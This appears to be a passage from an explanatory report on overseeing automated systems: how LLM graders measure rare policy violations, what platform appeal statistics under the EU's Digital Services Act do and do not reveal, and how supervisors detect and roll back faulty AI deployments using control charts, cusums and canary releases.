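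The model grades from a written rubric. Pinterest gives it a policy description reviewed by specialists and asks for a label, a short reason and a level of confidence. The wording of the instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. Tian and colleagues tested GPT-5 with one prompt meant to keep false positives low and another meant to balance false positives against missed violations. With the balanced prompt, GPT-5 caught 24 percentage points more of the violations and wrongly flagged 17 points more of the harmless posts.

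Engineers compare prompts by running them on the same gold set, so the winner's score is probably partly due to luck. A fairer test uses examples that specialists labelled after the engineers chose the prompt. Pinterest checks its model on the newest examples in each release to see whether it can handle new kinds of content. It also reruns the model on an old version of the gold set. If the score changes even though the posts, prompt and model haven't, the cause is probably a technical fault.

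Before Pinterest publishes a new measurement, the model's results must also fall within a set margin of the majority decisions of three human reviewers. People continue to label a random subsample afterwards, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. This check is useful, but the model can match the reviewers and still be wrong if they tend to miss the same rare violations.

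### A tiny false positive rate

An AI grader can be right 99.9% of the time and still nearly double the measured prevalence of a rare violation. Suppose one view in a thousand goes to a post that breaks a rule. The grader catches 90% of those views and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In a million views, the result is:

| | Breaks the rule | Follows the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | 900 | 999 | 1,899 |
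| Grader passes | 100 | 998,001 | 998,101 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The grader reports a prevalence of 0.19% when the true figure is 0.1%, and more than half of its flags are wrong. The false positive rate matters so much at this prevalence because harmless views outnumber violating ones by 999 to one. If violations made up 10% of views, the same grader would report 9.1%, which is fairly accurate.

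A supervisor who knows the grader's error rates can undo the distortion with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Here *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate. In the example, (0.1899% − 0.1%) / (0.9 − 0.001) gives 0.1%, the correct answer.

It is hard to measure *f* precisely. Suppose experts check 10,000 harmless posts and find that the grader wrongly flagged 10 of them. Their best estimate of *f* is 0.1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The corrected prevalence could then be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.16%, which tells the supervisor little. Narrowing that range to between 0.08% and 0.12% would take about 100,000 harmless posts, or more than 800 hours of checking at 30 seconds each. An error in *r* matters much less. If recall were 80% or 100% instead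 of 90%, the corrected prevalence would be 0.11% or 0.09%, respectively.

The correction also fails when the error rates are measured on posts unlike those in the main sample. If the supervisor measured *f* on a gold set full of borderline cases and got 0.5%, the formula would return a prevalence of about −0.35%. Pinterest therefore estimates both rates from posts drawn in the same way as the main sample. It weights them by views because the grader may do worse on posts that many people see.

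When a grader has already labelled a very large number of posts, people can estimate prevalence better by checking its flags. In the example, reviewers who checked a random 400 of the 1,899 flagged views would find about 190 real violations, which would put the share of correct flags between roughly 43% and 52%. Multiplying that by the 0.19% of views that were flagged, then dividing by a recall of 90%, gives a prevalence of 0.09% to 0.11%. The review would take little more than three hours. The supervisor should mix in posts that the grader passed, to keep reviewers from deferring to it.

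This shortcut still depends on the grader's recall, which is harder to measure on a live platform. The grader missed 100 violations among nearly a million views, so a reviewer who checked 2,000 of the passed views at random would probably find none. The supervisor has to estimate recall from known violations in a gold set, or use another model's risk scores to choose which passed posts to read.

Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure. It applies the correction when the estimated false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between the model and human reviewers grows nearly as large as the changes the company wants to detect. In the example, the false positive rate is more than half of the measured figure, so the correction is necessary. Without it, the chart would understate progress. If true prevalence fell by half, from 0.1% to 0.05%,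 the measured figure would fall by only about a quarter, from 0.19% to 0.145%. If a model update raised the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.15%, measured prevalence would rise to 0.24% with no change in what users saw.

Changing from human graders to a model can also make prevalence appear to change when it hasn't. People tend to miss rare violations. If the true prevalence were 0.1%, a reviewer who missed 30% of violations and flagged nothing wrongly would report 0.07%. The reported figure would then jump to 0.19% when the model took over.

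### Pinterest's models against its reviewers

Pinterest's researchers say that their automated pipeline performs "on par with human review" because its accuracy is within about 3.2% of a human reviewer's and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is within about 0.5%. Those figures match GPT-4.1's results in Tian and colleagues' comparison, where the model's false positive rate, the share of harmless posts it wrongly flagged, was 20 percentage points higher than a single reviewer's. Its F1 score was still similar because it also caught 9 percentage points more of the violations. The gap in false positive rates is probably much smaller on ordinary posts than on a gold set of difficult ones, but that rate is the most important number for measuring rare violations, and a similar F1 score is weak evidence of a similar false positive rate.

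Most of the other models in that comparison also wrongly flagged more harmless posts than a reviewer did. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a balanced prompt, caught 22.5 percentage points more of the violations than a reviewer but wrongly flagged 47.7 percentage points more of the harmless posts. Only GPT-5, with the prompt designed to limit false positives, wrongly flagged no more harmless posts than the reviewer, and it missed 10 percentage points more of the violations.

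Newer models did much better. *Measuring the Prevalence* reports tests in two policy areas, again giving the results as percentage-point differences from a single trained reviewer who wasn't a policy specialist.

| Grader | Violations caught, area A | Harmless posts flagged, area A | Violations caught, area B | Harmless posts flagged, area B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
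| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −8.0 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |
| Majority of three model answers | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

No model beat the single reviewer in both respects, whereas three people did in both areas. Gemini came closest, because its extra catches outweighed its extra false positives slightly in area A and clearly in area B. GPT-5.4 would be the safer choice for measuring something very rare. The results for area A may slightly overstate the models' performance, because engineers had already tuned the prompts there to reduce false positives.

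The researchers present the majority vote of three models as an improvement on typical single models, and it was more balanced than any of them. But it improved on them less than three independent opinions should have. If we again assume that a single human reviewer catches 80% of violations in area B, GPT-5.4 would catch 72.5%, Gemini 88.2% and Claude 75.9%. A majority of the three would catch about 89% if their mistakes were independent. Based on the published difference, the majority would catch 79.6%. The panel seems to have consisted of these three models. If so, models from three different companies often missed the same violations.

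### Grading every output

A random sample with correct labels is still useful when a model can grade every output, because grading everything removes sampling error but not the model's grading errors. The grader in the earlier example would still give a rate of 0.19% if it examined all million views. A random sample of 20,000 views with correct labels would give a more accurate estimate of 0.1%, plus or minus 0.04 percentage points. Grading every output can, however, find individual cases that a sample would miss.

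The grader's bias is hardest to detect when the grader resembles the system it supervises. Suppose the clothing shop's chatbot answers 10,000 questions about refunds and gets 300 wrong, 200 of them because it misread an ambiguous sentence about sale items. The shop's AI grader misreads the sentence in the same way, so it approves all 200. It catches 90 of the other 100 mistakes and flags no correct answers. The dashboard therefore shows an error rate of 0.9%, when the true rate is 3%.

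The Rogan–Gladen correction won't fix the estimate if the gold set leaves out the ambiguous sentence. The grader will score 90% recall on the gold set, and the corrected error rate will be 1% when the true rate is 3%. The grader would also count a chatbot's right answers as mistakes if the chatbot read the sentence correctly, so that chatbot would get worse marks and the shop could draw the wrong conclusion from comparing it with others.

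Moderation has the same weakness when one model both removes posts and measures what remains. A coded insult that the model doesn't understand stays up and goes uncounted. Pinterest reduces this risk by keeping the model that labels its samples separate from the models that enforce its rules. A supervisor can go further and choose a grader from another company, though the results from Pinterest's panel suggest this won't eliminate shared mistakes.

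A small number of human labels can expose a shared mistake if it is common enough. Of the 9,910 refund answers that the grader approved, 210 were wrong. An employee who read 300 of the approved answers at random would find about six wrong ones, and would probably notice that most concerned sale items. The employee could also combine this sample with the mistakes the grader caught to get a rough estimate of the true error rate. If the shared mistake affected only one answer in 10,000, the employee would almost certainly miss it.

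The employee has to judge each answer against the shop's actual policy before seeing the grader's verdict. If the grader drafts the labels and people only confirm them, its misreading of the sale policy can end up in the gold set, and every later test will count it as correct.

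## What do appeals and complaints reveal, and what do they miss?

Appeals and complaints reveal particular mistakes, including some that graders miss because only the affected person knows the facts. They don't reveal how often a system is wrong, because many people who could complain never do. An appeal is a form of exception review started by the affected person rather than by a rule, a score or an alarm.

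### From notice to outside review

Suppose a platform removes the photo of the sleeping colleague for bullying. The woman who posted it receives a notice that names the rule and explains how to appeal. In the EU she has a legal right to a free second review by the platform. If she loses, she can take the dispute to an independent out-of-court body. If the platform instead leaves the photo up after her colleague reports it, he can challenge that decision in the same way.

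A second review helps most when the reviewer has information that the first reviewer lacked. The woman can explain, for example, that she and her colleague are friends. Without that explanation, the second reviewer has only the same photo and caption as the first. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's appeals process makes it hard for users to give explanations or evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denies breaking the law.

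Appeals Centre Europe, one of the out-of-court bodies, asks the platform for the disputed content and decides whether the platform followed its own policies, according to the centre's *Transparency Report* (2026). If the content doesn't arrive within 30 days, the centre may rule for the user by default. A decision takes 65 days on average, and the platform doesn't have to follow it.

### How many people appeal, and how many win

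Since the EU's rules took effect, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally, according to the European Commission. The figures for the second half of 2025 differ widely between platforms. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* tabulates the appeal figures below from the platforms' own files. The action counts come from *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) and cover actions the platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules.

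| Platform | Actions | Appeals | Appeals per 100 actions | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 15.4 million | 6.0 | 46.2% |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 8.7 million | 15.5 | 39.9% |
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 6.6 million | 3.9 | 30.1% |
| YouTube, including ads | 78.2 million | 7.0 million | 9.0 | 9.6% |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.13 million | 0.7 | 11.8% |

The figures for appeals per 100 actions are rough. Some appeals concern posts that a platform left up, so they don't correspond to any action in the table. The platforms' records also conflict. TikTok reported 258.7 million actions in its transparency report but only 169.2 million in the EU's public database. Using the lower count would raise its figure from 6.0 to 9.1.

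Online shops reverse far more decisions. Maynard reports reversal rates of 93.5% at SHEIN and 90.3% at Google Shopping. A seller may win by sending a missing document, even if the shop's first decision was reasonable on the evidence it had. Apple, by contrast, reversed only 8 of 370 decisions, or about 2%, that App Store advertisers and other account holders appealed (Rijo, 2026, *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions*). Such a low rate could mean that Apple decides carefully or that it rarely changes its mind.

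Companies also influence who appeals. YouTube issued 1.5 million suspensions in the half-year for "manifestly unfounded" complaints. This probably deters some junk appeals, but it may also deter people with good cases who fear a penalty.

### What a 40% reversal rate means

The people who appeal aren't a random sample of everyone who lost a post, so a reversal rate of 40% doesn't mean that 40% of removals were wrong. In this invented example, two platforms have the same reversal rate but very different error rates.

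| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 500 | 2,000 |
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 200 | 200 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 300 | 300 |
| Reversal rate | 40% | 40% |
| Wrongful removals never corrected | 300 | 1,800 |

On a hypothetical Platform A, 5% of removals are wrong and 40% of the people wrongly affected appeal. On Platform B, 20% are wrong but only 10% of the people wrongly affected appeal, perhaps because the appeal button is hard to find. On both platforms, wrong removals that are appealed make up 2% of all removals, so a supervisor needs to check a random sample of all removals to tell the platforms apart.

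In the example, the second reviewers never make mistakes. If they misjudged a tenth of the appeals on Platform A, they would restore 180 of the 200 harmless posts and 30 of the 300 that broke a rule. The reversal rate would rise to 42%, and one in seven reversals would be a mistake.

A change in the share of appeals that succeed is also hard to interpret. It would fall if Platform A stopped making its most obvious mistakes, but also if the company introduced one-click appeals and more people whose posts broke the rules appealed.

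Successful appeals can still help check a platform's other claims. Instagram reversed about 3.5 million decisions, or 6.2% of its actions, yet Trujillo and colleagues found that it reported 97% precision for its automated moderation. If that precision applied to all 55.9 million actions, only about 1.7 million would have been wrong, half the number that Instagram reversed. The two figures may be compatible, since the precision figure covers only automated systems and some reversals concern posts left up. But Meta would have to explain the gap before anyone could rely on the 97%.

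Facebook's figures are easier to reconcile. Facebook reported a precision of 96%, which would imply about 6.9 million wrongful actions, and it reversed 2.0 million decisions. If both figures are right, at least 70% of the wrongful actions were never corrected on appeal.

### Mistakes that nobody reports

A customer has a reason to complain when a chatbot wrongly refuses her a refund, but if it grants one she wasn't entitled to, she may not notice the mistake, and has a reason to keep quiet if she does.

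Suppose the clothing shop's chatbot wrongly refuses 100 refunds and wrongly grants 100 in a month. If 40% of the customers it wrongly refused complain and 1% of those it wrongly paid tell the shop, the shop learns of 40 wrong refusals and one wrong refund. The shop responds by making the chatbot more generous, and the next month there are 50 wrong refusals and 300 wrong refunds. At the same reporting rates, the shop learns of 23 mistakes instead of 41, although the chatbot has made 350 instead of 200. The shop could find the wrong refunds by checking every payment against the date and terms of the order.

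People deceived by an ad may not know it. A runner who buys shoes advertised as preventing injuries will probably credit the shoes if she stays healthy and blame something else if she gets hurt. Someone who sees through the claim loses nothing and can scroll past without complaining. In the year to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe reviewed more than 2,100 posts and ads that had been left up. Only 30 of these cases were disputes about advertising, though the centre had recently started accepting such disputes. Meanwhile, an ad can reach a huge audience. Apple's App Store ads had appeared 12.3 million times in the EU before the company pulled them.

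In content moderation, the person harmed by a post may never see it. If co-workers share a photo of a sleeping colleague in a group he doesn't belong to, he can't report it. If he does find it, he may decide that complaining would only make things worse at work.

Organisations that look for violations can fill some of these gaps. The Slovak association digiQ sent the centre hate speech in Slovak that platforms' filters had missed or never assessed. The centre ruled against the platform in 84% of the cases it reviewed. But complaint numbers then depend partly on where such groups work. Belgium and Slovakia were among the five countries with the most eligible disputes per person, and both have organisations that submit disputes in bulk, so moderation may be no worse there than elsewhere.

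### Tracing an appeal back to its cause

One successful appeal can reveal a mistake that affects many people, but only if someone looks for the cause. In 2022 the Oversight Board ruled on a cartoon of police violence in Colombia that Meta had wrongly added to a matching bank, a collection of images whose copies its software finds and removes. Of the users who lost a post, 215 appealed, and 98% of those appeals succeeded. Yet Meta left the cartoon in the bank, where it could trigger more removals, until the case reached the Board.

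The reviewers had judged nearly all of those appeals correctly, but Meta had no process that connected their decisions to the bank. The Board recommended that Meta reassess any entry with high rates of appeal and of successful appeal.

A supervisor can do this by recording which entry, rule or document led to each output, then counting the successful appeals against each one. Suppose reviewers wrongly restore 5% of the posts that break a rule. If a bank entry is correct, the chance that at least three of its first four appeals will succeed is about one in 2,000. Three successes would be a good reason to pause automatic removals for that entry until a specialist has checked it. The cartoon would almost certainly have met that test after four appeals. If 100,000 correct entries each received four appeals, the test would produce about 50 false alarms, which specialists could check in a day or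 two.

A few successful appeals can be good evidence of a problem with image matching, because copies of an image usually deserve the same decision. They are much weaker evidence of a problem with a broad rule, such as the one on bullying, which covers very different posts. The supervisor can group successful appeals under a broad rule by language, subject or model version to find what the mistakes have in common.

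After correcting the entry, the platform should also restore the posts of people who never appealed. The clothing shop has the same duty to customers who got the wrong answer about sale items but didn't complain. Otherwise, corrections mainly benefit people with the time and confidence to object.

### Appeals against disabled accounts

Meta terminated 43.7 million Instagram accounts in the EU in the first half of 2025, 40.4 million of them automatically, according to its *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025). Most were terminated under its account integrity rules, and many of those were presumably fake. But real users also lose accounts, along with their contacts, photos and sometimes their income.

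*Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (Oversight Board, 2026), published in June 2026, was the Board's first decision on a permanently disabled account. The Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers and had posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed with the ban but criticised how Meta had reached it. Meta had not reviewed the threats promptly. It acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, and staff identified the threats only after two rounds of complaints. The Board pointed out that someone without such connections would have had no recourse.

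The case drew more than 750 eligible public comments, mostly from users who said they didn't understand why Meta had disabled their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many said that Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others said that strangers had taken over their accounts and broken the rules, or that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The comments show which mistakes Meta should look for but not how common they are, because people with a grievance are much more likely to comment than people without one.

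The Oversight Board treated the case as a pilot and offered principles for the whole industry rather than formal recommendations. It said companies should publish clear rules for disabling accounts, give detailed reasons, let users explain their appeals in writing, and publish figures on how many accounts they disable and why.

The Board also wanted penalties between a warning and a permanent ban. Meta doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. Before a ban, it only stops users from broadcasting live, which many never do. The Board suggested blocking new posts for a set period instead. That would also make mistakes less harmful, since a wrongly suspended user would keep the account while someone reviewed the case.

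Engadget reported in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* that it was unclear whether Meta would make substantial changes. The Oversight Board plans to take more account cases and expects to make formal recommendations in them.

### When another model decides the appeal

Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business on Facebook and Instagram, with nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, saying Hanson had broken its fraud rules. She appealed, and a week later Meta replied, "You cannot request another review of this decision." *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the case from a New York Times investigation and describes the appeal as automated. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review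 appeals.

Meta replied that its older tools, not its new AI systems, had banned the five accounts the Times asked about. Even if so, that doesn't explain why the appeals failed. Meta had said in March that it would give AI more power to handle appeals, as Constantin notes, but that people would keep a key role in appeals against disabled accounts. A key role doesn't mean a person decides every such appeal, and users usually can't tell whether a person was involved.

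The Board considers an appeal ineffective if it sends the same information through the same automated process. A different model may help, but only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose Platform A gives its 500 appeals to a second model, which correctly rejects the 300 that have no merit. It repeats the first model's mistakes on 120 of the 200 wrongful removals and restores the other 80. The reversal rate falls from 40% to 16%, which a manager could easily mistake for an improvement in moderation.

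An independent reviewer should therefore judge the case before seeing the first verdict and have access to evidence that the first system lacked, such as the user's explanation or records of a hacked login. A model that reads explanations also needs a way to check them, because people can lie. The reviewer must be able to restore the post or account and to report a faulty rule to someone who can change it.

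The supervisor can test whether an appeal reviewer is independent of the first system by submitting appeals against removals that experts already know were wrong. If the reviewer upholds most of the first system's wrong removals, appeals add little protection. The test should include less obvious mistakes, such as those involving hacked accounts and posts in smaller languages, because testing only obvious ones would make the process look better than it is.

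Companies could afford to have people decide many more appeals. TikTok received 15.4 million EU appeals in the second half of 2025, or about 84,000 a day. At five minutes each, they would take about 870 reviewers working each day, or a total staff of roughly 1,200. That is a large team, but far smaller than the hundreds of thousands of people TikTok would need to approve every upload. A company that wanted fewer reviewers could let a model grant the clearest appeals and have people decide the rest. A person would then make every rejection, where a mistake leaves the user with the fewest options.

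### What out-of-court decisions add

Outside reviewers are less likely to share a platform's blind spots or defend its past decisions. They often disagree with platforms, as Appeals Centre Europe's decisions from April 2025 to March 2026 show.

| What the platform did | Decisions after reviewing content | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Left content up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
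| Suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% |

The centre also made 7,378 default decisions in users' favour because platforms hadn't supplied the content. Counting those would raise the overall rate from 59% to 88%. Default decisions probably explain much of the 85.5% that Maynard reports for all EU out-of-court bodies in the second half of 2025. A default is a good reason to criticise a platform for not cooperating, but it isn't evidence that the original decision was wrong.

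These disputes are an even less random sample than internal appeals. Users submitted about one out-of-court dispute for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. Those who persist may have unusually strong cases or just be unusually determined. Three civil society organisations accounted for about half of the centre's reviewed decisions on content left up, and they presumably chose posts they believed broke the rules.

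Platforms also influence which cases are selected, because they control the evidence. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. If Meta found evidence more easily in cases of clear violations, the 35% overturn rate for suspensions would understate the share of disputed suspensions that were wrong.

The mix of disputes can change the overall overturn rate even when moderation stays the same. In the year to September 2026, Appeals Centre Europe received 43,000 disputes and overturned 74% of the decisions it could review (*Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media*, 2026). Moderation may have worsened, but fraud and scams had also become the largest category of eligible disputes by the second half of that year. In its earlier report, the centre had overturned 80% of decisions to leave up suspected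 scams, though it had reviewed only 45. Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports a lower overall rate, 52% of resolved disputes, from an earlier count by several out-of-court bodies.

Users can win a dispute without the platform acting on the decision. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from the three organisations and knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. In a dispute from another group, it found that a TikTok video had used AI to attribute false words about the war in Ukraine to a newsreader. The centre ruled that the video broke TikTok's rules, but the video was still online in mid-April 2026.

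## How do supervisors notice that a system has gone wrong and stop it?

Supervisors notice most failures because something they measure regularly has changed, such as the error rate in a daily sample, the number of refunds, or the score on a set of test questions. They can then restore an earlier version, limit what the system can do, or hand its work to people. The damage done in the meantime depends on three quantities:

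extra bad outputs = added error rate × outputs per day × days until the failure stops

Suppose a support chatbot sends 100,000 replies a day, and an update makes an extra 1% of them wrong. If the company fixes the problem five days after the update, customers will have received 5,000 extra wrong replies. If it takes five hours, they will have received about 200. That time includes noticing the problem, deciding what to do and doing it.

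### What changes

Many failures begin with a company's own edits. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told its programming assistant to write no more than 25 words between actions and to keep final replies to 100 words unless a task needed more. The company had found no harm in weeks of internal testing. When it later ran a broader set of tests, performance fell by 3% on one of them, and it withdrew the instruction four days after introducing it, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

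Two earlier changes had also made the assistant worse, one by reducing how long it reasoned by default and the other by accidentally discarding its earlier reasoning. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

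Performance can also fall when nobody has touched the model or its instructions. On 5 August 2025, a bug began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. A routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic then increased the share of misrouted requests, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the company's tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Engineers began deploying a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the bug appeared.

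A company that rents its model from a supplier may find that the supplier has updated it. Pinterest uses a fixed version of its AI grader where possible and tests every update on its gold set.

Other changes come from outside the system. A delivery strike can fill a chatbot's queue with questions its documents don't cover, and scammers reword their ads once a platform learns to recognise them. Engineers call such changes drift, particularly when they are gradual. Restoring an earlier version won't help, because it would face the same questions and scammers.

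### Control charts and cumulative sums

A control chart is a graph of a measurement over time, with limits that the measurement should rarely cross unless something has changed. Suppose reviewers grade a random 300 of the chatbot's replies each day and usually find about nine wrong, or 3%. Through chance alone, the count typically differs from nine by about three, which is its standard deviation. The usual limits are three standard deviations from the average, so the supervisor investigates if the count rises above 18. After the faulty update, reviewers find an average of 12 wrong replies a day, which is well within the limits.

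A cumulative-sum chart, or cusum, is better at revealing small, lasting changes because it adds up evidence from many days. Each day the supervisor subtracts 10.5, which is halfway between the usual count of 9 and the 12 that would indicate a problem, from that day's count and adds the result to a running total. If the total would fall below zero, the supervisor sets it to zero. The alarm sounds when the total exceeds 15, or five standard deviations. In this invented series, the faulty update goes live at the start of day 4.

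| Day | Wrong replies out of 300 | Count minus 10.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 11 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 7 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 13 | +2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 11 | +0.5 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 14 | +3.5 | 6.5 |
| 7 | 10 | −0.5 | 6.0 |
| 8 | 15 | +4.5 | 10.5 |
| 9 | 12 | +1.5 | 12.0 |
| 10 | 9 | −1.5 | 10.5 |
| 11 | 16 | +5.5 | 16.0 |

The cusum alarm sounds on day 11, after eight days and about 8,000 extra bad replies. The control chart gives no alarm because no daily count exceeds 18.

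*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, calculates how long each method takes on average. Its figures can be converted to days in the chatbot example.

| True change | Control chart | Cusum |
|---|---|---|
| None (days until a false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| Extra 1% of replies wrong | 44 | 10 |
| Extra 2% wrong | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| Extra 3% wrong | 2.0 | 2.6 |

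These figures assume that the measurements follow a bell curve. Counts as small as nine are slightly skewed, so the control chart would take about 29 days to detect the extra 1%, still nearly three times as long as the cusum. The control chart detects large failures slightly faster, so quality engineers often use both.

A supervisor can get earlier warnings by accepting more false alarms. Lowering the cusum's alarm level from 15 to 12 would reduce the average delay in detecting the extra 1% from about ten days to eight, but a single chart would give a false alarm every 168 days instead of every 465. A company with 50 charts, one for each of five subjects in ten languages, would get a false alarm about every three days instead of every nine. Staff who keep investigating false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously.

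Grading more replies shortens the delay in detecting a problem without adding false alarms. With 1,200 graded replies a day instead of 300, an extra 1% of errors would be a change of two standard deviations, and a cusum would detect it in about four days.

The supervisor can also make the chart more sensitive just after an update, when a fault is most likely, by starting the running total at half the alarm level. According to the textbook chapter, the chart then detects a change of one standard deviation after an average of 6.35 measurements instead of 10.4, while false alarms become only slightly more frequent, occurring every 430 measurements on average instead of every 465.

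### Counting actions and rerunning tests

Refunds, password resets and account deletions leave records, so software can count them every few minutes without anyone having to grade the chatbot's replies. If it normally issues 100 refunds an hour, the count will typically vary by about ten by chance, so 150 in an hour would justify an immediate alarm. An alarm on password resets might have shortened the six weeks during which attackers exploited Meta's support assistant, if the extra resets stood out from the normal number.

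A shop that watches its refund count for signs of a fault should compare it with recent orders or with the same hour in previous weeks, because refunds also rise after a big sale. An unusually low count can be a sign of a fault too. If no customer has reached an employee since noon, the system may have stopped handing customers over to staff.

Software can also look for visible signs of a fault. In August 2025 another bug at Anthropic occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the company has since added a check for unexpected characters before each release.

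Fixed test cases can reveal a fault before customers see it. The clothing shop could keep 200 questions with known answers, including one about returning a sale coat after three weeks, and put them all to the chatbot whenever someone changes the model, the instructions or the returns policy. The shop can also add a test for each mistake that customers report. But a small set can't reliably detect small changes. If the chatbot normally passes 90% of the questions, a fall of three percentage points means only six more failures, which could easily be chance when its answers vary from run to run. A fixed set also misses new questions that customers start asking later.

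Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on every change to its coding assistant's instructions and removes lines one at a time to see what each does. After the 2025 bugs, it also decided to test the live service continuously, because pre-release tests can't reveal a fault that appears when traffic later moves to different servers.

### Pinterest's weekly alerts

According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Pinterest averages its daily prevalence estimates over seven days, and software alerts an on-call employee when that average shifts by more than a set amount.

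That amount is the minimum detectable effect, the smallest real change that a test has a good chance of revealing. Pinterest calculates it for an 80% chance of detection and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. For a comparison of two separate weeks, the researchers give an approximate formula:

minimum detectable effect ≈ 0.76 × (margin of error for one day / prevalence)

If the daily margin is 8% of the prevalence, the minimum detectable effect is about 6%. Pinterest reports typical values of 5.0%, 6.0% and 6.5% for three policy areas. These are relative changes, so a 6% rise might take prevalence from 0.100% to 0.106%. The area with the 5.0% figure uses 10,000 labels a day, while the area with the 6.5% figure uses 100,000, because the areas differ in how common violations are and how well the risk scores identify them.

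Using the minimum detectable effect as the alarm level makes the alarm less sensitive than the 80% figure suggests. If prevalence really rises by 6%, the measured change will fall below 6% by chance about half the time, and there will be no alert. The real rise would have to be nearly 8% for an 80% chance of an alert. But false alarms are also rarer, occurring in about one comparison in 200 rather than one in 20 under the formula's assumptions.

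Averaging over a week also delays the alarm. If prevalence suddenly rises by 10%, the weekly average won't be 6% higher until the fifth day, whereas a 50% rise would push it past that level on the first. Comparing each week only with the previous one can miss a slow rise. Prevalence could rise by 1% a week for a year, ending up 68% higher, without triggering the alarm. A supervisor can detect this by also comparing each week with a fixed starting point.

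When Pinterest's figures show a rise in a type of violation, staff check the grading before they treat the rise as real, because a few more false positives can look like a large rise when the violation is rare. Software grades the same sample again, and specialists check the posts that contributed most to the rise. If the grading was wrong, the company corrects the figures for the affected days.

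The researchers say that grading problems and changes in what people post about cause more of the daily fluctuation in many policy areas than sampling does. They therefore treat their formula as a best case and check it against past fluctuations.

A fall in prevalence deserves the same suspicion, since the grader may be missing new violations.

Checking takes time, and users may be seeing harmful posts in the meantime. The supervisor can take a cautious, reversible step before the check is finished, such as pausing automatic deletions or having employees handle one kind of refund.

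### Limiting the damage in advance

Companies often release a change to a small share of traffic first, a practice called a canary release. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* says the share is typically 1% or less. Google's *Canarying Releases* explains that some defects appear only when a new version handles real traffic, however thorough the tests were.

If the faulty chatbot update went to 1% of traffic, it would produce about ten extra bad replies a day instead of 1,000, but the supervisor would also have fewer replies to check. For an 80% chance of noticing that the error rate had risen from 3% to 4%, the supervisor would need to grade about 2,500 of the new version's replies. That would take two and a half days, even if an accurate grader scored every reply. By then about 25 customers would have received an extra bad reply, compared with 2,500 if everyone had got the update at once.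 If a release stays at 1% for only an hour, the supervisor will detect only severe faults.

A cap limits the damage even if nobody is watching. If the refund tool stops after 150 refunds in an hour, a fault that would have sent 2,000 can send only 150 before an employee has to look. On a very busy day, the cap will make some honest customers wait. It also won't stop a chatbot that sends a normal number of refunds to the wrong people.

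### Stopping the system and repairing what it did

Software can restore the previous version automatically when a measurement crosses a limit. This works best for measurements that arrive quickly and are hard to misread, such as failed payments or a sudden jump in refunds. A rise in a grader's error rate is a weaker reason for automatic rollback, since the grader may be wrong. The company has to keep the old instructions and policy documents along with the old model, because restoring only the model may create a combination nobody has tested.

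If there is no good version to restore, people or a fixed script can take over. A script might say that the shop can't answer questions about sale returns in the chat and link to the policy. Switching off one subject is often better than switching off the whole chatbot. Suppose a bad reply costs $20 and making a customer wait an hour costs $0.25 in goodwill. The extra 1% of errors costs about $830 an hour, but switching off the whole chatbot and making everyone wait would cost about $1,040. If all the extra errors concern sale returns, which account for 5% of replies, switching off only that subject prevents them for about $52 an hour.

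Employees can't suddenly take over 100,000 replies a day, so the company has to decide beforehand which cases they will handle if the system is stopped and what happens to the rest. An advertiser can return to its last approved ads. A platform can go back to an older classifier or hide suspected violations temporarily instead of deleting them.

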